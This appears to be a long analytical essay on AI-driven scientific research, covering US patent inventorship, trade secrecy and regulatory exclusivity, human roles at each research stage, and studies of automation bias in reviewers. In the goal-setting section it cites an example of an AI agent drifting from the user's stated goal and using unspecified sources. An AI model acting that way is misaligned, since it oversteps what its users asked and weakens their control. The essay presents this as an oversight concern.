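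A patent application seldom describes who contributed what. The company's internal reports do, but a busy scientist could have AI write those too. The same AI might then design an enzyme and write the scientist's explanation of why she chose it. Even if she read the explanation and sincerely agreed with it, it would be poor evidence that she had done the reasoning herself. A lawyer would learn more by interviewing her without notes.

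AI drafting can also change what the named inventor must have conceived. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that drafting systems can suggest amendments to the claims, and US inventorship depends on the claims. Suppose Elena conceived the enzyme with her two replacements, and the drafting system adds a claim to twenty other combinations to stop competitors from avoiding the patent with minor changes. If nobody conceived those versions, the new claim may have no inventor. Human attorneys broaden claims too, but the company could name an attorney as an inventor if that attorney supplied an inventive idea.

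An opponent might obtain these records in a lawsuit. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests that challengers ask for every prompt and output from the drafting tools, and says courts have not settled whether privilege protects those prompts and outputs.

### Doing without a patent

A company whose invention has no human inventor can also go without a patent. Shchetynin and colleagues mention trade secrecy and publication as alternatives, and drug companies can also use regulatory exclusivity. None of the three requires an inventor, so the inventorship rule doesn't influence research whose owners are content with one of them.

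**Trade secrecy** protects information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can last indefinitely, but it does not stop a competitor from discovering the same thing independently or working it out from the product. It therefore suits things that customers never see, such as a manufacturing process, a catalyst that stays in the factory, or data from failed experiments. Elena's company could keep the enzyme's sequence secret if it used the enzyme only in its own recycling plant, but if it sold the enzyme, a competitor could buy some and determine the sequence.

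Secrecy may become less attractive as AI improves. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that AI scientists built on similar models are likely to follow the same research paths. A competitor with a similar system might then need only weeks to find an enzyme that a company had kept secret. A patent would protect the enzyme even if the competitor found it independently.

**Publication** gives no exclusive rights, but it stops others from patenting the published invention, because it is no longer new. This is enough for a company that earns its money in other ways, such as selling the laboratory's services, and only wants to remain free to use its own discovery.

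**Regulatory exclusivity** rewards a company for getting a medicine approved. In broad terms, the regulator will not approve a cheaper copy that relies on the original company's trial data until the period ends. In the United States it lasts:

- five years for a drug with a new active ingredient;
- three years for a change to a known drug, such as a new use, that required new clinical trials;
- seven years for a drug for a rare disease, where it also blocks competitors that have run their own trials of the same drug;
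- twelve years for a new biological medicine, such as an antibody.

The European Union's standard term has long been ten years from approval, though the EU is reforming it.

How well exclusivity replaces a patent depends on the medicine. A patent on a conventional drug usually runs well beyond the five years of exclusivity, so a company that relied on exclusivity alone could lose several years of high prices. For an antibody, twelve years of exclusivity may be nearly as good as a patent. Castleman's disease is rare, so exclusivity could also reward someone who tested adalimumab, the treatment that an AI system ranked first for it. But doctors could still prescribe cheap copies approved for other diseases. The inventor rule therefore affects conventional drugs and other products that competitors can analyse and copy much more than it affects factory processes.

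These exits also affect how much outsiders can check. Other scientists can test an invention by following the description in its patent. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that denying patents to AI-generated discoveries could lead well-funded companies to keep them as trade secrets, resulting in "increased opacity". Nobody seems to have measured how many companies have chosen secrecy for this reason. If this prediction is right, a strict inventor rule would keep people involved in some projects but lead companies to conceal others.

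### Candour in publications

Researchers who publish without seeking a patent can be much more open about what AI did. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The method solved a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

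Another paper from the same month, *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), credits Claude Opus 5.5 with discovering an initial algorithm and a proof that a related problem is hard. The human authors refined and simplified both. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) discloses that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra.

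In a US patent dispute, a statement like Khanna's would be close to an admission that the invention had no human inventor. In a paper it does the authors little harm, because authorship does not depend solely on having had the idea. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* explains that publishers' guidelines bar AI systems from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work. In *Flows in High Degree Places*, the human authors accept that responsibility and say they verified the results, which is closer to oversight than anything the inventor rule requires.

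The comparison is not entirely fair to patent applicants, because a mathematical method is generally not patentable by itself and these authors probably were not risking a patent. A chemist who wants both a paper and a patent has a harder choice, since a competitor's lawyer can quote the paper in court. Google and Molecule.one have announced that they invented their reaction "near-autonomously". If they obtain a US patent on it, a challenger could quote that announcement, and the companies' lawyers would have to explain what the people did.

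## Where people stand in automated research, and where patent law needs them

People's role in an AI-driven research project varies by stage. A project requires choosing a goal, forming a hypothesis, designing experiments, running them, interpreting the results, changing course and deciding what to patent. AI systems now do some of the work at every stage, and the people who remain often work at stages that count for little in patent law.

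US patent law requires one or more people to have had a complete idea of the claimed invention at some point, but it does not require a person at any particular stage of the research. A stage therefore matters legally if a person could form that idea there. A safety officer would instead look for stages where a person could prevent harm or catch a mistake.

| Stage | Does a US patent need a person here? | What a person here could stop |
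|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | No, and choosing it is not enough | A harmful or pointless project |
| Forming a hypothesis | Often, because the inventive idea may form here | A theory that rests on bad data |
| Designing experiments | Only if the design helps complete the idea | A dangerous mixture or a missing control |
| Running experiments | No | A leak, a fire or a mislabelled sample |
| Reading results | Someone must recognise the invention | A false positive or an overlooked side effect |
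| Changing course | Not always, but a change can make someone an inventor | An error that carries over into every later round |
| Deciding what to claim | The inventors must have conceived everything claimed | A claim to things that do not work |

Four projects show how people and AI systems divide research work. DN1 is an experimental antibiotic from researchers at MIT and the Broad Institute. Rentosertib is an experimental lung drug from the company Insilico Medicine. Adalimumab is an established arthritis drug that an AI system matched to Castleman's disease, and ORI is Tencent's system for designing enzymes. The published accounts describe laboratory work, so they cannot establish who the legal inventors are. That would depend on the wording of the patent claims and on what each person had in mind.

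### Choosing the goal

People chose the goal in all four projects. Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues wanted molecules that would kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, including drug-resistant strains (MRSA), but not resemble existing antibiotics (*A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, 2025). Ren, Aliper and colleagues wanted a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and kills half of untreated patients within two to three years (*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, 2024).

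Choosing a goal also means deciding how to score success. King points out that people normally define the problem a predictive model works on, select its data and set its measure of success. Krishnan and colleagues, for example, had their software discard molecules that seemed likely to poison human cells. Similar software with the opposite preference would search for poisons. Someone who sets or approves the goal is therefore in the best position to stop a harmful project. This role does not make anyone an inventor in the United States, though it may in Germany.

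King thinks people are still better than AI at identifying important questions rather than merely tractable ones. But companies do not always use people for this, since GPT-5.4 and Maria picked their own research area.

Even when a person sets the goal, an AI agent may drift from it. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, describe a user who asks for a report on climate policy. The agent might shift the focus from the costs of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to a warmer climate because it found new scholarship there. It might also use sources other than those the user specified. In a laboratory, a person who approved the goal would need to check later that the experiments still served it.

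### Forming a hypothesis

AI did some of its most striking work at this stage. The hypothesis behind rentosertib was that blocking a protein called TNIK would reduce scarring. Insilico's PandaOmics software ranked TNIK first among possible targets, using data from patients' tissue, networks of interacting proteins, and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. Researchers had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but Ren and colleagues write that nobody had studied it as a treatment target for this disease.

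The software produced the ranking, but the team had considerably narrowed which targets could rank highest. The team restricted the software to kinases, a family of enzymes that regulate other proteins, and to receptor kinases. It also turned on filters for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could act on the target.

According to Penn Medicine (2025), a machine-learning tool ranked adalimumab as the most promising treatment for Castleman disease among 4,000 existing drugs. Adalimumab blocks a protein called TNF, and separate experiments run in parallel suggested that TNF might play a key role in the disease, according to The ASCO Post's *Using AI to Identify Treatment Options for Castleman Disease*. These experiments were a much better check on the ranking than a person judging it plausible, because they could have implicated a different protein. In a letter to the *New England Journal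 of Medicine*, Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) reported the remission of one patient, who had been about to enter hospice care. A single case is little evidence of how often the drug would work.

In the search that led to DN1, each hypothesis was a molecule. The team gave one program only ammonia, methane or water to build on and gave another no starting material. Together the programs generated 29,014,974 structures.

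This stage matters a lot in patent law because a complete idea of a new drug includes its structure. People can also catch errors here that no later experiment will reveal clearly. Ren and colleagues mention "batch effects", which are differences in data caused by how laboratories processed the samples rather than by the disease. A biologist who knows where the samples came from might recognise one, but somebody who sees only the final ranking probably would not.

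### Designing the experiments

Krishnan and colleagues had to narrow 29 million molecules to a number they could make and test. They found that one program's molecules would be very hard to make, so they concentrated on the other's. Software then filtered these for high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity and little resemblance to known antibiotics. People inspected the remaining 4,831 by hand and kept 90, judging how easily chemists could make each one and how varied the set was. A synthesis company reviewed the 90, and the team then obtained and tested 22.

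Only about one in 6,000 generated molecules reached a person, so if the filters threw out a better antibiotic than DN1, no reviewer could have noticed. The manual stage was still substantial. At a minute per molecule, it would have taken about 80 hours. The reviewers also assessed whether a chemist could make each molecule in practice, which the software judged poorly.

People at Insilico intervened earlier. Before the company's software, Chemistry42, designed any molecules, the team chose the pocket of the protein TNIK that the molecules should fit into, which is where TNIK normally binds ATP. The team configured the software to look for molecules that would form a hydrogen bond at one particular point and have a water-repelling part to fill a cavity deeper inside. Filling that cavity should make a molecule less likely to block other kinases.

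For the same reasons as in Elena's case, it is uncertain how much of this makes someone an inventor in the United States. But a person can do the most for safety at this stage, because the experiments are specific enough for a chemist to see that two reagents should not be mixed, before any of them is run. In the Google and Molecule.one project, chemists checked the 384-experiment plan at this stage.

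### Running the experiments

Automation of the physical work varies widely. According to a press release in The Scientist from Sino Biological, a laboratory supplier, Tencent's researchers used the company's kit to produce and screen ORI's enzymes. ORI is therefore less automated than Elena's laboratory, which tests its own enzymes. Testing of rentosertib has been more automated. *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent* reports that an automated robotics laboratory tested whether rentosertib suppresses harmful changes in ageing cells. In the self-running laboratories that Sisson describes, graduate students still fix the robots, sometimes remotely.

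Patent law requires almost no human involvement at this stage. A technician does not become an inventor by carrying out someone else's complete idea, so a company can replace all its technicians with robots without losing any patent rights. But a serious laboratory fire can start during this work, and a technician in the room may smell a leak or notice a mislabeled tube when someone fixing a robot remotely might not.

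Machines can do some of this checking too. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, a 2026 review, describes a system called LabOS that analyses first-person video of people at the bench, compares their work with reference steps and flags any deviation in real time. According to the review, such checks are necessary before anyone can safely connect AI planning to laboratory execution. Here the machine supervises the people, which may well prevent accidents but doesn't help them judge whether the AI system's plan was good.

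### Reading the results

Krishnan and colleagues tested 22 molecules that their software had scored as promising and that people had also looked at. Six stopped *S. aureus* from growing. The other 16 were found to fail in an experiment that a robot could have run, which counts somewhat against the idea that a human reader is the main protection against a model's mistakes. The team advises analysing model outputs case by case and testing the promising ones, because its models can produce false positives.

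People are more useful for noticing effects that nobody asked about. Krishnan and colleagues chose their molecules only for their scores against *S. aureus*, but they also tested them on other species and found that four of the six successful molecules worked well against the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea. A system that reports only its target score could just as easily miss a harmful effect, such as damage to a type of cell that the team had not planned to test.

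Under US law, at least one inventor must recognise and appreciate what they have made, so someone has to read the result that the company wants to patent, but nobody has to read the other 21.

### Changing course

Insilico's first TNIK blockers bound strongly to the protein, but liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with liver enzymes that process many other drugs, and they hardly dissolved. Further work on these faults led to rentosertib. In the USPTO's cancer-drug example, Marisa and Naz became inventors by correcting a fault in this way, so this is one stage where patent law rewards someone for finding a problem.

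People's corrections can also fail. In another part of the antibiotic project, Krishnan and colleagues built molecules around a promising chemical fragment, F2. A medicinal chemist picked the best five of 210 candidates, but none was practical to make. The team then trimmed the fragment to solve this problem, and 16 of the new molecules reached the laboratory. Only one affected the bacteria, and only weakly. Of 12 molecules bought from a catalogue, all containing the whole fragment, six worked. Trimming the fragment was a sensible decision, but it removed something the molecules needed, and the team again learned this only by experiment.

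ORI adjusts its enzyme designs largely by itself. The laboratory measures how much of each enzyme it produced and how active the enzyme was, and the model uses these measurements to improve the next sequences. This is efficient if the measurements are right. If something in the test makes a bad enzyme look active, the system will produce more enzymes like it, and each round will seem to confirm the last. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error". A person could catch the error by repeating a measurement with a different method, but confirming a result doesn't usually make someone an inventor.

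*EnzymeRSI* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an enzyme-design system that also revises its own methods. One loop develops new algorithms for predicting and selecting enzymes. Another changes the workflow around the AI model but not the model itself. The paper also specifies a cloud laboratory that would feed physical measurements back into the system. This makes oversight difficult because a person's approval of a workflow may mean little once the system has revised it. As a useful safeguard, the design links each measurement to a frozen record of the decision that came before it, so an auditor could see what the system had decided before the result was available.

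### Deciding what to claim

How far a company can safely extend a claim beyond the molecule it tested is partly a scientific question. The antibiotic project also produced NG1, a drug candidate for gonorrhoea. Krishnan and colleagues made 74 close relatives of NG1, but only eight worked, and those needed at least 32 times the concentration that NG1 did. A broad claim to that family would therefore cover many useless molecules.

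A chemist who knew these results could stop a lawyer, or a drafting system, from claiming too much. The company has a legal reason to ask her, because the inventors must have conceived everything that each claim covers. The inventor rule probably requires the closest human attention during claim drafting, which is the last stage, after the experiments are over.

### How much of the work people still do

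These four projects are snapshots, and some are already old for this field. King's 2026 survey finds that most AI systems used in science still automate only one task. King thinks that machines can now do the individual parts of research and that the remaining problem is to join them.

King says people have a better grasp of the physical world, more flexibility and more unwritten know-how about experiments, as well as moral responsibility. A laboratory needs these strengths when a robot spills something or a plan looks subtly wrong. But they matter in patent law only when they lead to an inventive idea, so a company could keep its inventors and still lose much of this experience.

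The parts of automated research that run entirely on computers can be very fast. Hou and colleagues report that the loop that develops algorithms in EnzymeRSI took 1.13 hours to reach a rank correlation of 0.307 on a test called TadA-Bench. A perfect ranking would score 1, so the result was far from reliable and would still need a lot of correction through laboratory experiments.

If AI systems become better than people at choosing experiments, the inventor rule may not be enough to keep people in charge of the experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system needed half as much laboratory work as a top expert to reach the same result. Experiments that cost $1 million when the system chose them would cost $2 million when the expert did. A company with the major drug from the earlier calculation, where falsely naming an inventor carried an expected loss of $240 million, could easily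 afford the difference, but the maker of the minor device could not. Even the drug company could spend less by letting the AI system choose the experiments and having its chemists modify the best result. That would give it an inventor, but it would remove people from the stage at which they can prevent an accident.

Physical laboratories probably change more slowly than software because robots break and reagents take time to arrive. In October 2026, chemists still had to check and correct the Google and Molecule.one project's plan.

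### What the inventor rule leaves out

Inventorship rules and human oversight differ first in timing. A court decides who invented something after the research is over, often years later. If the company named the wrong person as inventor, the court can invalidate the patent, but it cannot reverse physical harm from the research, such as an explosion. The risk of a lawsuit also doesn't give anyone a reason to be present on a particular day, because a person can contribute the inventive idea before the robots start or, on the generous reading of US law, understand it after they stop.

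Mukherjee and Chang argue that when a person and an AI agent keep responding to each other, nobody may be able to work out later who contributed what, because each prompt depends on the machine's previous answer and each answer depends on earlier prompts. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent because no one can separate them.

This seems too pessimistic for laboratories. Insilico's team can point to the pocket it chose, and Krishnan's to the 90 molecules it kept. A dated record like the one in EnzymeRSI would show that a decision came before a measurement. But Mukherjee and Chang are right about the cases that matter most here, in which a chemist has a long exchange with an AI system and reaches an idea that neither had at the start. Even a complete log of who typed what would not be enough to tell who had the insight.

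The second difference is that the inventorship rule applies only to what a company claims, and most laboratory work never appears in a claim. If the antibiotic team claimed only DN1, patent law would require someone to have conceived that one molecule. It would not require anyone to understand the other 21, the 16 weak molecules built on the trimmed fragment, or the ones that chemists failed to make. Failed runs can be among the most informative for an overseer, because they show where the system's predictions are unreliable. They can also be wasteful on a large scale, and an inventor has no duty to notice that waste.

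Suppose a self-running laboratory looking for a pesticide makes a compound that is extremely toxic to people. The company will not want to sell the compound, so it will not patent it or need a human inventor for it. Patent law therefore gives the company no reason to have anyone look at it. The inventorship rule encourages human attention to results in proportion to their commercial value, and the most dangerous result may have none. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap, since it exempts AI systems built solely for scientific research.

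Finally, one person can be enough. If a single chemist conceived everything in the claims, having fifty people follow every step would not make the patent more secure on inventorship. A patent on a molecule needs one human inventor whether the system tested 22 molecules or 22,000.

### Why the rule may still help

Even so, a rule that focuses attention on the most valuable output has some merit. An overseer cannot study everything a fast laboratory produces. If she has time for only one molecule out of 22,000, a good choice is the one the company plans to make by the tonne or give to patients, because a mistake with that molecule would affect the most people.

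The US test also requires more than a quick review. Someone who has conceived every element of a claim knows the product far better than a manager who has read a summary and clicked "approve". The inventor may notice that part of the molecule resembles something known to damage the liver, or that the last step of the synthesis leaves behind a solvent that is undesirable in a medicine. She also knows enough to understand a colleague's concerns.

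This could matter for compounds like Insilico's early ones, which bound strongly to TNIK but showed faults in tests of what the liver would do to them. A laboratory runs such tests only if a person or a system specifies them, and a chemist who has to understand the molecule well enough to be its inventor is more likely to do so.

How much an inventor's scrutiny adds depends on who else will examine the product. New medicines go through animal studies and clinical trials whether or not their inventors were attentive. Rentosertib had a first safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a later trial in 71 patients in China, which found the drug safe and tolerable but recorded rare cases of liver toxicity. An inventor could not have learned from the drug's structure how often that would happen. Scrutiny by the inventor probably adds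 more for an industrial enzyme or a catalyst, which may go into use after much less testing by outsiders. But companies can often keep such products secret instead of patenting them.

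## Whether people who must review machine output catch its errors

An inventor's close knowledge of a molecule protects people only if she uses it to spot the AI system's mistakes. No published experiment seems to have tested whether inventors do this. The nearest evidence comes from studies of students at simulated flight controls, airline pilots, radiologists and, more recently, doctors who consult language models. In every group, some people accepted or overlooked machine errors they could have caught, though how often they did so varied widely.

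### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks what the machine missed. Elena would make an error of commission if she approved an enzyme that her laboratory's system recommended on the basis of a faulty measurement, even though a second instrument gave a conflicting reading. She would make an error of omission if the system reported only each enzyme's activity and she overlooked signs of a toxic by-product in the raw data.

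In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

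The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students obeyed 3.92 of them on average. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, although their other instruments showed each instruction was wrong.

Blind trust doesn't explain this very well, because the students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 81%, when it was 94%. They also did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. A company that looked only at the overall score would miss that its staff had become much worse at catching the aid's failures.

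Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained missed errors mainly in terms of attention. People doing several things at once give less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. Other proposed causes are that people like to save mental effort, trust the machine's judgment over their own, and feel less responsible when they share a job with a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey also point out that someone can look straight at contradictory information without taking it in. A log showing that Elena opened a data file would therefore be poor evidence that she had checked it.

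### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Radiologists resemble inventors more than students do, because they are experts who interpret evidence in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion at every level of experience:

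| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate the harm. They compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from right suggestions helping the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real products in ordinary practice. Few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong on 30% of cases. Still, very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

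Another mammography study found errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader's detection rate for cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system had missed them. The readers also spent less time on those cases, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI system falsely reported an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. The very experienced readers called it normal in 19 of 30 both times. With 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts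 are immune, but it supports the pattern in the mammography study that experience reduces the bias.

### Doctors who consult language models

Language models explain their advice in fluent, confident prose, which could make their mistakes more persuasive than a mistaken score given without explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly, but doctors do follow errors in such models' advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors' diagnoses were 73% accurate, compared with 85% for the doctors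 who received the original advice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its advice is harder to verify. This is worrying for automated science, where checking a claim about a new enzyme may mean making the enzyme again.

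Doctors also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. A later trial, which gave doctors patient information in stages, found a modest improvement.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) describes a trial in which some patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. When a classifier tried to identify those consultations from the doctors' notes, it did little better than guessing, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the researchers didn't count errors in this comparison, so the result doesn't show whether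 the doctors would have caught a bad assessment.

### Peer reviewers and programmers

Evidence on scientists who check AI-written research is thinner and mostly anecdotal. In January 2026 TechCrunch reported that GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero confirmed 100 invented references, a mistake typical of language models, in 51 papers, about 1% of the total. Several expert reviewers would have read each of those papers. But the scan could not count papers that reviewers had rejected because of invented references. Reviewers also rarely look up every reference, so the scan is better evidence of what they check than of how well they judge it.

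Programmers who use AI may misjudge its output as well. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant was a very early one, so the result is weak evidence of how secure AI-written code is today, but people who use newer assistants may still be overconfident.

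A newer experiment suggests that using AI may hinder people from learning the skills that reviewing requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing bugs. This fits Bainbridge's warning about lost practice. A chemist whose system designs every molecule could also lose the skill needed to check its designs after a few years.

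### When people and AI decide together

A reviewer who misses some errors is still useful if she catches others and does little damage. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss.

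People and an AI system together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI system alone when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI system was 73% accurate at two tasks. People were 81% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, and people and AI together reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination reached 69%, four points below the AI system alone. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

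The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI hurt performance when they had to choose between fixed options, but seemed to help slightly when they had to create something. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, although the gain on creative tasks could have been due to chance. If the pattern holds for laboratories, Elena would add more by modifying an enzyme than by choosing one from the system's list of forty. Modifying it also gives her the stronger claim to inventorship in the United States, so on this point patent law may encourage the more useful kind of involvement.

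These experiments all appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, which makes the finding about stronger AI systems more relevant. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on matching photographs of faces, notes that in the earlier studies it reviews, people with AI help never did better than the AI system alone.

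Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which any participants learned the right answer after each decision. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no such feedback.

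When participants received both feedback and explanations from the AI system, the person and the system together tended to outperform whichever was better alone. They clearly did worse than that when participants received explanations but no feedback. No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between the studies could explain this. But feedback plausibly helps, and laboratories often get it when the next experiment shows whether the AI system was right, as happened with Krishnan's antibiotic candidates. However, this feedback covers only the molecules that somebody tests.

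### What makes people check

Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students doing a simulated flight task made fewer errors of omission and commission when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for narrower things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

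Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel about as responsible as an experimenter can make them feel. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their own performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only when they analysed the results afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

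In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events, probably because someone who knows about the bias can question advice on the screen but has nothing to question when no advice appears. The crews shared a screen and an aid, so the result doesn't count against Baum and Laux's proposal for a second overseer who is independent of the work.

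Several experiments have tested whether it helps people to form their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that made people think first, such as by asking for their own decision, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People also liked these designs less, so a busy laboratory might not keep using them.

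Answering first can also make reviewers less likely to accept correct advice from AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI. Those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Committing to an answer seems to make people more stubborn in general, as well as more alert to mistakes.

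Writing Sterne Kessler's conception report is fairly close to answering before seeing the AI's output, as long as the scientist predicts a result and does not just describe a goal. Completing a required number of AI iterations does not resemble answering first.

Time pressure may harm review less than one would expect. Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon an initially correct estimate about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. A laboratory that runs all night could still produce more results than its reviewers can read, which is a different problem from having to judge each one quickly.

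### Does signing a declaration change behaviour?

A US inventor must sign a declaration, and signing might make people more careful or more honest. But the best-known experiments on signatures and honesty turned out to be unreliable. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in PNAS that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a statement of truthfulness at the top instead of at the bottom. Governments around the world spent time and money putting the idea into practice.

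All five researchers later tested the finding again with two colleagues. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 people. One of them repeated an original laboratory experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. Signing first made no difference to how much people cheated. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, presented evidence that somebody had fabricated the data in the 2012 paper's insurance experiment, and PNAS retracted the paper.

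These studies mainly compared signing at the top with signing at the bottom, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. Research on honesty oaths addresses that question more directly. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who could earn more in an online game by evading tax. Ten oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect, and neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which would work best.

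An inventor's declaration might therefore reduce lying if it is worded well, but nobody seems to have tested the actual wording. Its timing is also worse, because the players took their oath before they could cheat, whereas Elena might not sign until after she has written the reports that exaggerate her role. People can also sign many documents without reading them, as the mass sign-offs in insurance and mortgages show.

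Even an oath that always kept people honest would do little for oversight. The players knew what they had earned and only had to decide whether to admit it. An oath could discourage Elena from claiming an idea she knows came from the machine, but it can't help her notice a flaw she has missed.

### When the system knows more than its reviewer

In all these experiments on automation bias, the researchers knew the right answer, but in advanced research the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average.

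Astra initially scored lower because the graders marked several of its answers wrong for differing from the specialists'. When the graders looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every one of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale. Experts rechecked six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. These flaws had made the models look substantially worse than they were.

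Reviewers who overrule such a system can easily add more errors than they remove. Suppose that Astra gets 98 of 100 calculations right, and that a good physicist reviews them all. She catches one of the two errors but also objects to about five of the correct answers (5%). If she replaces every answer she objects to, the number of wrong answers rises from two to about six.

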